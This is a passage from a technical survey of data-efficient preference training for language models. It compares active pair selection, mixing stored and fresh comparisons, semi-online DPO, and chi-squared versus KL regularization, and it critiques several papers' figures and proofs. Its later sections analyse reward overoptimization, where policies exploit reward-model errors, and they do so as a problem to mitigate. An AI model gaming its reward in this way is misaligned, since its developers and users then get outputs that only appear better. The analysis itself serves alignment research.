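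The fairest test of pair selection is to compare the online and information-directed procedures. Both use the current policy, the affirmative nudge and 16 responses per prompt, but the information-directed procedure reached higher win rates. Apart from how they choose pairs, they differ only in that the information-directed procedure's main reward model ends in a small network instead of a single linear layer. That change didn't help the other procedures, so the higher win rates probably come from how the pairs are chosen.

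The benefit of online updates is harder to isolate. The offline policy trained on random pairs of its own responses, while the online policy mostly trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses. Some of the online procedure's advantage may therefore come from the larger contrast within these pairs instead of from fresher responses. The periodic procedure doesn't help separate these two effects at 20,000 labels, because it is the same as offline training until its first update, after 25,600 labels.

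The saving in labels doesn't seem to require generating more responses. The information-directed procedure generates 32 responses per label, including those for unlabelled prompts, or 640,000 for 20,000 labels. The offline procedure generates four responses per label, two to be labelled and two for training the policy, or 800,000 for 200,000 labels. These counts leave out the computation for training, scoring and tuning.

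### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would do as much as a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, since no run used more than 200,000 labels. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each procedure, where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the policy wins half the time, and b controls how quickly it improves.

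The number of offline labels needed to reach the same win rate grows as the number of information-directed labels raised to the power k, where k is the ratio of the two values of b. For the saving to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, k must be about 2.2. If k were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and if it were 1.5, about 70-fold. A modest error in the fitted slopes would change the projection a lot.

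The formula also assumes that every procedure would eventually win all its comparisons, given enough labels. In the 2024 experiment, the win rates for all four selection rules seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward model. With a larger model, the win rates might level off much later, but the data up to 200,000 labels can't show when.

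### What the simulation leaves uncertain

The measured tenfold saving also has limits. The same model supplied the labels and judged the final policies. The test prompts were new, but a policy that had learned the judge's biases would still score well on them. Since the information-directed procedure learns the judge's preferences faster, it would also learn the judge's errors faster. The simulated labeller also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the ensemble assumes, but real people may not.

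The offline data came from the starting policy, so the comparison doesn't measure how many labels would be saved relative to using a stored corpus of other models' responses. Such a corpus might teach the policy either more or less than the offline data did, and it may be free.

Other researchers can't easily check the result. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it. They also took the prompts from an internal collection and developed each procedure by trial and error. An independent test with human labellers would be much stronger evidence, and a well-funded laboratory could afford the 20,000 labels needed per run.

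### Why an informative pair can be a poor training pair

Asghari and colleagues put the label savings from earlier active methods at twofold to fivefold, although a tenfold saving had been reported for the reward model in the 2024 experiment. In some later tests, active selection did worse than random selection.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected responses from 30 open models to UltraFeedback's prompts. They used an ensemble of reward models to help choose one pair of responses per prompt, and a language model to label it. They then used each set of pairs to train Tülu 3's starting policy with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the policy's average gain over four benchmarks and the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2, both in percentage points.

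| Pair chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (infomax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two candidates for best (double Thompson sampling) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Infomax and double Thompson sampling, the two ensemble rules from 2024, produced worse policies than random selection. Double Thompson sampling found good responses but often paired two of similar quality, and DPO learns little from such pairs. The two rules that selected for a large difference in quality outperformed random selection with 60,000 pairs while using only 5,000 to 10,000. Active selection saved far fewer labels for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on a full set chosen without active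 selection.

This seems to contradict *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which relied on the same kind of infomax rule, but the two methods use the labelled pair differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the policy directly on it. Asghari and colleagues used it to improve the reward model, then trained the policy mostly on responses that the reward model scored far apart. A developer with a reward model can therefore label one pair and train the policy on another, whereas ordinary DPO has to train the policy on the labelled pair.

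Infomax improved the reward model by 1.9 points more than random selection did, a difference Melikidze and colleagues consider within noise. The responses they used came from 30 different models, so random pairs were already varied. Sixteen responses from a single policy are more alike, so a selection rule may help more there.

The results also depend on the loss function. Random selection worked much better with IPO and SimPO, another DPO variant, than with DPO, although it needed a large dataset. The pairs that worked best for DPO needed no labels, because each combined a response from a large model with one from a small model, as in delta learning. But those pairs produced by far the worst reward model in the table, so a developer who needs a reward model still needs labels.

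### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges. The active method first picks the prompts for which the policy's output has the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest difference in the policy's implied rewards. It did not consistently achieve a higher win rate than random selection, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long.

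They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs. But their method is a poor test of ensemble uncertainty. It uses only one model, and its second step favours pairs for which the policy predicts a clear winner, whereas *CoAct* describes the rule from the same earlier work as picking the least certain pairs. Like Melikidze and colleagues, they trained the policy directly on the selected pairs.

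Active selection did help prevent collapses in the least stable runs. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with a judge called Beaver-7B, random selection lowered its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, so some runs lost far more ability than others. With active selection, the average change was +0.1 points and the standard deviation was 0.4. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models. A developer could instead test each run and discard the occasional collapses, which may be more efficient than selection that takes 20 times as long.

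### Choosing prompts before generating responses

DOTA, the method in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, instead chooses prompts before generating responses. It gives each labelled pair the score

log π(loser) − log π(winner)

which is high when the policy finds the losing response much more probable than the winning one. DOTA averages these scores over each group of similar prompts, adds a bonus for groups it has rarely sampled, and generates the next responses from the group with the highest total. The bonus shrinks during training, so the method samples widely at first and later concentrates on the groups where the policy makes the most mistakes.

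Zhang and colleagues compared DOTA with random selection and with using every prompt. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, with accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks and computation in units of 10^18 operations.

| Prompts used in each round | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| None, starting model | 36.7% | – |
| Random 30% | 39.3% | 5.8 |
| 30% chosen by DOTA | 42.8% | 6.0 |
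| All | 42.4% | 19.8 |

At almost the same cost, DOTA gained more than twice as much accuracy as random selection. Results for two smaller Qwen models were similar.

The theory behind the score is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues argue that a high-scoring pair produces a large DPO update. But DOTA resets the reference policy to the current one at the start of every round, so every pair starts the round with the same DPO loss, whatever its score. The score also depends on length, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a pair with a 200-token winner and a 150-token loser scores 50, and the same pair with the labels reversed scores −50. DOTA may therefore favour groups of prompts for which the labeller prefers longer answers.

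A reward model labelled all the pairs, so the experiment saved computation but no human labels. The method could also work with human labellers, since it scores each group from pairs that already have labels. If the results were the same, a developer would need about 30% of the labels needed for the full set of prompts.

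## Combining an existing corpus with fresh comparisons

Developers can buy fewer labels by carefully selecting which pairs to label. Those who already have a corpus can also learn from its pairs and pay for new ones only to get information the existing pairs lack. Bose and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and compared its guarantee with the limits of using either existing or new pairs alone.

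### What the old pairs leave to learn

Suppose a programming assistant's responses differ in only two features, politeness and whether the code runs. Every stored pair compares a polite response with a rude one, and the code runs in both. The labels show how much people value politeness, but more such pairs will never show how much they value working code. New labels are most useful for pairs in which only one response has code that runs.

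Bose and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features. They use d_hyb for the number of directions (features or combinations of features) that vary too little in the stored pairs to estimate their effect on the reward from the labels. The stored responses can be poor as long as they differ in the right features.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO) adds old pairs to XPO, the method that rewards unfamiliar responses. Before each update, the developer draws γ pairs at random from the old corpus, then trains the model by minimizing the DPO loss on these and all the new pairs, plus XPO's bonus term.

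When γ is zero, the algorithm is XPO. A very large γ makes the old pairs dominate and discourages exploration, so Bose and colleagues set γ proportional to T, the number of new labels.

The resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most the order of √(d × d_hyb / T). Bose and colleagues prove that for either source alone, there are problems where the shortfall is at least on the order of √(d²/n) after n labels. The table works through an example with d = 100 and d_hyb = 10, omitting constants.

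| Data | Shortfall after 100,000 labels | Labels needed for a shortfall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pairs only, or new pairs only | 0.32 | 1,000,000 |
| Old pairs plus new ones (counting only the new labels) | 0.10 | 100,000 |

The reduction is d/d_hyb, or tenfold here. However, the hybrid bound also contains a large factor omitted so far, R × e^(2R) for rewards that range from 0 to R, so the number of labels grows with R² × e^(4R). When R is 1, this multiplies the number of labels by about 55, from 100,000 to 5.5 million. The limit for a single source has no such factor, so the hybrid guarantee is better only when rewards span a narrow range.

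The proof, as outlined, also has a doubtful step. The number of labels needed is proportional to a sum over all d directions, but the proof counts only the poorly covered ones. By its formula, a well-covered direction still adds log(1 + 4/λ) when γ equals T, where λ is the average squared difference between paired responses along that direction. Because feature vectors have a length of at most 1, λ can average at most 0.044 over 90 directions, so these directions add at least about 4.5 each on average. A poorly covered direction adds about 12.9 when T is 100,000. The sum is then at least 535, compared with 1,290 without old data. The bound also doubles this figure to account for the old pairs, giving 1,070. The saving is therefore at most 17% instead of 90%, and the best choice of γ raises it only to about 37%.

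The idea behind HPO may still be right. If a developer has a million old pairs and buys 10,000 new labels, the old pairs should determine the value of the features they cover far more precisely than the new ones could. But the bound doesn't establish how much this saves.

The experiment is a small simulated bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and receives feedback. It has 500 possible responses described by 100 features, and it uses no language model. HPO started with 500 pairs sampled from the reference policy, too few for offline methods to find a good policy. With the same total number of pairs, including those 500, HPO came closer to the optimum than the purely offline and purely online methods. Since the initial pairs came from the reference policy, the simulation doesn't test HPO on a corpus written by other models.

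### What practical methods add to the corpus

All but one of the other methods for language models work without estimating which directions the corpus covers. The methods differ mainly in how much new data they require.

| Approach | New responses | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mix stored pairs with the model's own | One batch before training | For the model's own pairs |
| Design a varied set of responses in advance | Two batches | For both batches |
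| Penalize drift on the policy's samples | Throughout training | None |
| Reweight the stored pairs | None | None |
| Replace stored labels with a reward model's probabilities | None | None from people |
| Refresh the policy's samples at intervals | Throughout training | From a reward model or an answer checker |

### Mixing the two sources equally

*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) uses ordinary DPO to train on preference pairs drawn half from a stored dataset and half from the starting policy. A 27-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred responses. The paper compares this mixture with the same number of pairs from each source alone, using two starting policies and prompts from two datasets. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

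| Training pairs | Tülu 3, UltraFeedback | Tülu 3, HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.1, UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Stored | 14.2% | 14.7% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| The model's own | 15.2% | 15.3% | 27.3% | 25.1% |
| Half of each | 20.6% | 21.1% | 29.4% | 29.1% |

The two sources did about equally well alone, and the mixture did better in every column. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, by about one point or less. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval over using one source. That figure matches only the Tülu columns, and the average over all four columns is 4.5 points. The smallest gain, on UltraFeedback with Llama 3.1, could be due to chance, because a win rate near 28% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

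The better source of training responses depended on the topic of the AlpacaEval prompt. Training Llama 3.1 on its own responses rather than stored ones gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in programming, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower in personal recommendations. Longer responses didn't explain the pattern.

This would make sense if a model's attempts at a mathematics problem include both right and wrong answers, which a label can separate clearly, while its attempts at a poem resemble each other. But the evidence is weak. A topic with 80 prompts would have a standard error of about five points, larger than the differences in writing and recommendations. An AI judge also decided which mathematical answer was better, so the results don't directly measure correctness.

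UltraFeedback's responses came from many models, so the mixture may have succeeded because its training data was more varied. Li and Khashabi tested this by making Llama 3.1's own responses more varied. Sampling with more randomness lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for a different answer each time lowered it to 21.4%. In both cases, the responses became worse as they became more varied. The reward model also scored the mixture's data much higher than any of these samples, so the stored responses may have contributed quality as well as variety.

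Other proportions did worse than equal shares. Keeping only the 40% of stored pairs with the highest total reward, and mixing them with an equal number of the model's own pairs, raised the win rate further. This selection requires a good reward model but no new human labels for the stored pairs.

Mixing uses both sources at once, but Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr did best when trained on stored pairs first and its own pairs afterwards. Li and Khashabi's comparison doesn't include that schedule. It might also have helped their two starting policies less, since both could already learn about as much from their own responses as from stored ones.

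### Designing half of the data in advance

Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of the data from the current policy, but they would replace the stored corpus with responses chosen to be as informative as possible. They aim to avoid the large first batch that on-policy DPO needs when the starting policy has poor coverage.

Their choice follows *G-optimal design*, a method from the statistics of experiments that picks the mixture of observations that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any prediction. Suppose responses differ in one feature that ranges from 0 to 1, and the policy writes only responses with values of 0.45 and 0.55, equally often. The feature's variance is then 0.0025, so comparing a pair of responses provides little information about how the feature affects reward. The optimal design samples 0 and 1 equally often, which raises the variance to 0.25. Each label then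 provides about a hundred times as much information about the feature's effect, if the reward differences are small enough to leave the outcomes uncertain.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the mixture of responses that best reveals the value of every feature.
2. Find the mixture of prompts that does the same across the whole set. Together, the two mixtures form the fixed half of the data.
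3. Label a batch drawn half from this design and half from the starting policy, and train on it with DPO.
4. Repeat once, with the newly trained policy in place of the starting one.

The designed half of the first batch teaches the policy enough about every feature to give it good coverage. The policy's own responses in the second batch can then make it more precise. An earlier method by Xiong and colleagues needs rounds in proportion to the number of features, so it might take about a hundred rounds for 100 features. Because the design never changes, a developer can generate and label the designed half before training begins, which would suit a labelling company's schedule.

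Each batch must contain on the order of d × R²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features, R is the maximum distance between the target policy's weights and the starting policy's, and ε is the permitted error. This number doesn't depend on coverage, but it is large. The theorem applies when ε is at most about 1/d. With 100 features, an R of 2 and an ε of 0.01, each batch needs about four million comparisons, ignoring constant factors.

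The design is also hard to compute for a language model because each prompt requires a separate calculation over every possible response. Kim and colleagues leave open how to avoid repeating the calculation for every prompt. A developer could make each calculation smaller by considering only a pool of responses from several models. This would also exclude meaningless strings that an unrestricted design might choose for their unusual features, but the guarantee would then hold only if the pool varied in all the features that matter.

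### Using new samples without labelling them

HyPO, which Song and colleagues built to fix DPO's weak control of drift, shares the full name Hybrid Preference Optimization with HPO but has little else in common with it. HyPO takes all its preference labels from the stored corpus and uses new samples only to measure how far the policy has moved.

Each update combines the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs with a KL penalty computed on new responses from the current policy. The penalty lowers the probability of each new response in proportion to log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is the same penalty that limits drift in online reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the responses.

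Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of online posts, with three runs of each method and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

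HyPO had a higher win rate and stayed closer to the reference policy. Its win-rate advantage is less certain for the smaller model, where results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO also limited the drift from overtraining when the larger model was trained for five passes over the data instead of one.

In a test on general conversation, the researchers trained only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. DPO raised its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the model's average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO may therefore help partly by preserving abilities the model already has.

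Li and Khashabi included HyPO in their comparison. It beat DPO on stored pairs by 3.5 to 3.9 points for Tülu 3, but for Llama 3.1 its advantage was 2.3 points on one dataset and zero on the other. Their equal mixture scored 1.5 to 2.9 points higher than HyPO. The mixture needs labels for the model's own pairs and HyPO doesn't, so HyPO may still suit a developer who has no trustworthy reward model and can't afford new human labels.

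### Reweighting old pairs

Another approach uses less compute because it generates no new responses and only changes how much each stored pair counts. Song describes a family of methods that weight each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its responses. A response that the policy would write twice as often as the model that supplied it might get a weight of 2, and one it would write half as often might get 0.5. The weights change as the policy does, so the weighted data come to resemble a fresh sample from it. WPO (weighted preference optimization) gives each pair one weight, while a related method, TIS-DPO, weights individual tokens.

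Weights based on whole responses can become extreme because token probabilities multiply. If the policy gives each token in a 200-token response a probability only 5% lower than the source model did, the ratio for the whole response is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004. A few pairs may then determine almost everything the policy learns. Statisticians estimate the number of equally weighted pairs that would carry the same information with

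(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If ten pairs in a set of 1,000 have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.01, the effective sample size is only about 39, so the developer would lose most of the benefit of a large corpus.

Reweighting also can't supply a good response that the corpus lacks, and it may give little weight to the responses that would most improve a weak policy. For example, weighting UltraFeedback's responses by Zephyr's probabilities would have favoured those most like the short answers Zephyr already produced.

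Li and Khashabi ran a related test in which they trained on only 10% to 50% of UltraFeedback's pairs, chosen by four different criteria, and left the rest of the recipe unchanged. Keeping the pairs with the highest reward generally worked better than keeping those to which the starting policy assigned the highest probability. The evidence is indirect because the test discarded pairs instead of reweighting them during training, but it suggests that resemblance to the policy's own outputs is a poor substitute for quality.

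### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Part of online DPO's gain comes from using a reward model that judges responses better than the policy does. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, asked how much of this gain a developer can get without generating any responses. Their method, DP3O, trains a reward model on the stored pairs and uses it to estimate the probability that each recorded winner is the better response. The policy then learns from both this estimate and the recorded label.

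In ordinary DPO, the target for every pair is that the winner should win with probability 1. DP3O's target is

α + (1 − α) × the reward model's probability

Suppose the reward model gives the winner a 0.7 chance of being preferred. The target is then 0.85 with α at 0.5, and 0.7 with α at 0. If the policy's implied rewards give the winner a 0.8 chance, DPO still widens the gap between the two responses' implied rewards. DP3O with α at 0 narrows it, because 0.8 is above the 0.7 target. A close comparison therefore has less effect on the policy than a clear win, although both have the same recorded label.

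The main experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and about 4,700 prompts from HH-RLHF. A larger reward model supplied the "true" labels and evaluated the results. Iterative DPO, the online method in the comparison, ran for three rounds. The policy generated eight responses per prompt, and the learned reward model picked the best and worst. The second column averages the win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

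| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Iterative DPO was almost five points ahead, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. DP3O achieved half of iterative DPO's improvement over DPO in about a third of the extra time. Most of the difference between the two methods appeared in comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, where iterative DPO won 61% of the time and DP3O won 53%.

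DP3O achieved half of online training's improvement with the same stored responses as DPO, so that half must come from the reward model. The other half needed new responses, although their quality and contrast may have mattered as much as their freshness.

Another test supports the view that a reward model learns something simpler than a policy does. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, a policy trained with DPO could memorize them all, while a reward model built from the same language model did no better than guessing. A learner that can't memorize random labels has to rely more on patterns shared by many pairs. Consistent with this, using a DPO policy instead of a reward model to supply the probabilities gave worse results.

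DP3O was more robust to bad labels than iterative DPO. With 30% of the labels flipped, its average win rate was 59.6%, compared with 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% flipped, which made the labels barely better than random, iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and DP3O to 39.9%. Iterative DPO trains on the responses its reward model rates highest and lowest out of eight, so it tends to select the reward model's worst mistakes and train on them as if they were certain. A developer with unreliable labels could therefore make its model worse by generating more data.

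The gain was smaller on larger models. DP3O raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 19.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

The policy can also learn the difference between two reward scores directly, an approach called *reward distillation*. Kim and colleagues show that its error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, because a score contains none of the randomness of a single choice. But the policy also learns the reward model's errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a method that learned from scores reached 64.6%, only slightly better than DPO.

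### How old can samples become?

All of these methods reduce the need for new responses, but a developer can also keep generating them less frequently. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many times they updated the policy before copying its weights to the machines that generate responses. Training is fully online if they copy the weights after every update, and offline if they never copy them after the start. They call anything in between *semi-online*.

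They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with DPO on two kinds of task. For mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and each pair consisted of a correct response and an incorrect one. For general requests, a reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems in Math500, length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with two judges, and scores on the difficult user requests in Arena-Hard.

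| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Never refreshed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| 5 | – | 78.7 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. On AlpacaEval, refreshing every ten updates kept 95% of the online run's lead over the offline run with the first judge. But relying on one benchmark is risky. On Arena-Hard, the score at ten updates was seven points below the online score when GPT-4o was the judge, though less than two points below with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversation runs didn't test intervals longer than ten updates, so the result for 100 may apply only to tasks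 with checkable answers.

These findings fit Tang and colleagues' observation that a little shuffling of online data did no harm. With ten updates between refreshes, responses are on average 4.5 updates old, while the offline run used responses from the starting policy for all 1,500 updates.

Refreshing less often saves time because the machines that generate responses don't have to wait for the latest weights. They also receive fewer copies of the model, which is about 16 gigabytes if it has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. *Asynchronous* training therefore runs generation and training at the same time on separate machines.

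Suppose generating a batch of responses takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 60 more. If the stages alternate, 1,500 updates take 50 hours. If they overlap, the updates take 25 hours, and the responses are only one update old. The saving is smaller when one stage is slower than the other. With 90 seconds for generation and 30 for training, overlapping reduces the total from 50 hours to 37.5, and the training machines are idle two thirds of the time. Moving machines from training to generation would then save more time than letting the samples get older.

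How old the samples can be also depends on the loss. The DPO loss makes no assumption about which model wrote a pair. PPO corrects for slightly old samples with probability ratios. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each response against the average of its group, uses similar ratios. But Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the proof behind PPO's correction doesn't carry over to GRPO, so they ran it only fully online. It did about as well as online DPO in mathematics and somewhat worse on AlpacaEval. *ASymPO* shows that asynchronous training with a poorly chosen loss can make a policy collapse even if the samples come from a recent copy.

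A developer who refreshes the samples must also decide whether to refresh the reference policy in the DPO loss. Kim and colleagues advise against resetting it to the latest policy every round. After each reset, the next round applies the same rewards on top of the changes they have already made, so ten rounds with β at 1 push the policy as far as one round with β at 0.1, and the policy ends up almost always writing the highest-scoring response. Keeping the original reference avoids this.

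Longer intervals would also make it easier to use human labels, which arrive in batches. With 64 pairs per update, a developer could have people label 6,400 pairs, enough for 100 updates, before sampling new responses. Llama 2's weekly batches averaged more than 70,000 comparisons. Training a policy directly on one of those batches would take about 1,100 updates, eleven times the longest interval that Lanchantin and colleagues tested.

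## Limits on exploration: reward errors, invalid outputs and live users

A policy that samples more responses is more likely to find good ones, but also more likely to find ones that the reward model overrates. While exploring, models that generate images or molecules can produce noise or impossible compounds, for which a reward score is meaningless. When customers supply the labels, they also have to see the experimental outputs. Developers have safeguards against all of these problems, but most safeguards slow the policy's improvement.

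### Optimism while collecting, pessimism when deploying

An exploration bonus raises the score of an unfamiliar response, whereas pessimism lowers it. If r̂ is a response's estimated reward and u is the uncertainty of that estimate, then

optimistic score = r̂ + u, and pessimistic score = r̂ − u

Suppose a familiar response has an estimated reward of 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.3. An exploring policy adds the uncertainty to the estimate, so it tries the unfamiliar response, whose optimistic score is 0.90 compared with 0.75 for the familiar one. A cautious policy subtracts the uncertainty and stays with the familiar response, because its pessimistic score of 0.65 is higher than the unfamiliar response's 0.30.

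The right rule depends on what happens after a mistake. During collection, a bad response uses one label, which improves the reward model. After deployment, the policy may give the same bad response to thousands of users before anyone corrects it.

A developer can therefore explore with one policy and release another. The optimistic policy writes responses for labellers, and the released policy, which is pessimistic, learns from all the labels. If the labels show that the unfamiliar response is worth 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.05, its pessimistic score rises to 0.75 and the released policy switches to it. If it turns out to be worth 0.4, users never see it. The developer must train two policies, and users must wait for improvements until labellers confirm them.

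### Why the KL penalty isn't cautious enough

A language model's uncertainty about every possible response is hard to compute, so developers mostly rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where reward estimates are accurate. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty is too weak to do this.

The reward errors that a policy can exploit depend on the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over its own responses, but the KL penalty grows only with the average logarithm of that ratio. In the earlier example, the policy writes one response 10% of the time, which is 22,000 times as often as the reference policy writes it. The KL divergence can still be below 1, but the average ratio is at least 2,200.

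Huang and colleagues' method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), penalizes the average ratio itself. This is equivalent to penalizing the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of the distance between two distributions. The method also keeps a KL penalty, which it needs in order to turn the objective into a loss like DPO's. For a pair in which A beat B, the loss is

−log σ( β φ(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β φ(π(B)/π₀(B)) ), where φ(z) = z + log z

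DPO uses the same loss with φ(z) = log z. χPO also clips the difference between the two terms to a fixed range.

The extra z has a large effect on responses that have become much more likely and little effect on those that have become less likely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the best policy under χPO's penalty can produce a response at most about 11 times (1 + 1/β) as often as the reference policy. Under the KL penalty, the limit is about 22,000 times.

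This limit makes the method pessimistic. Let D be the chi-squared divergence and ε² the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constants, errors can inflate the policy's apparent reward by at most √(D × ε²), while the penalty subtracts β × D. The penalty grows faster as D increases, so the policy's net gain from reward errors is at most ε²/(4β), or 0.025 when ε² is 0.01 and β is 0.1.

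### What pessimism gains and gives up

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses to one prompt. In the version below, the reference policy writes a decent response (reward ½) half the time, a worthless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time. One rare response is excellent (reward 1) and the other is worthless.

A set of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither rare response. The labels then can't show which of the two is excellent, and the reward model may pick the wrong one. The table shows the policies that DPO and χPO would ideally reach with this mistaken reward.

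| β | Probability of the overrated response, DPO | χPO | True average reward, DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The reference policy's average reward is 0.26. DPO does well at a β of 0.2 but is already worse than the reference policy at 0.1. A developer who can't see the true rewards may not notice the decline. χPO improves on the reference policy in every row. Neither method finds the excellent response, because no label distinguishes it from the worthless one. Finding it would take exploration, because pessimism can only make better use of existing data.

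χPO's guarantee has the same character. Its policy will do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Wu and colleagues' plain reward estimate also needs only single-policy coverage, but Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its reward alone, which favours a small β, where Wu and colleagues' bound becomes enormous.

They also show that the offline version of value-incentivized preference optimization, which adds a pessimistic term to DPO, can fail. It works only if the candidate policies satisfy a convexity condition that language models don't meet. XPO adds the same kind of term with the opposite sign and, surprisingly, needs no such condition.

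Huang and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using both losses. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and each win rate is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
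| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the variation between runs. χPO's advantage is that a poor choice of β or too much training does far less damage, though its win rate also fell by eight points between the second and fourth pass at the larger β.

β is hard to choose because the best value depends on how well the data cover a good policy, which nobody knows beforehand. The theoretical guarantee also assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, data covering one good policy are no longer enough for any offline method.

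### What fresh labels do to reward errors

New labels can correct reward errors, whereas pessimism only steers the policy away from possible ones. If training raises an overrated response from 0.1% to 30% of the policy's output, the share of pairs that include it rises from about 0.2% to 51%. This makes the reward model's error easy to find, as long as a reliable labeller, rather than the old reward model, judges the new pairs.

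*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated relabelling in a simulation where a "gold-standard" reward model supplied the true preferences. Over-optimization shrank with each round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold-standard model. The improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimization never disappeared.

Restarting the policy from the base model in each round was the most robust procedure. A restart discards behavior that the policy learned from earlier reward errors, but it also discards useful progress, which limits how much the policy can improve.

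Better reward models also help. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends using several reward models together. It describes earlier work in which larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. An ensemble can supply the uncertainty u in the pessimistic score.

Reward errors therefore count against new samples with old labels much more than against online data in general.

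### Training image generators on stored preferences

Most image generators are *diffusion models*. During training, the developer adds random noise to images and teaches the model to predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

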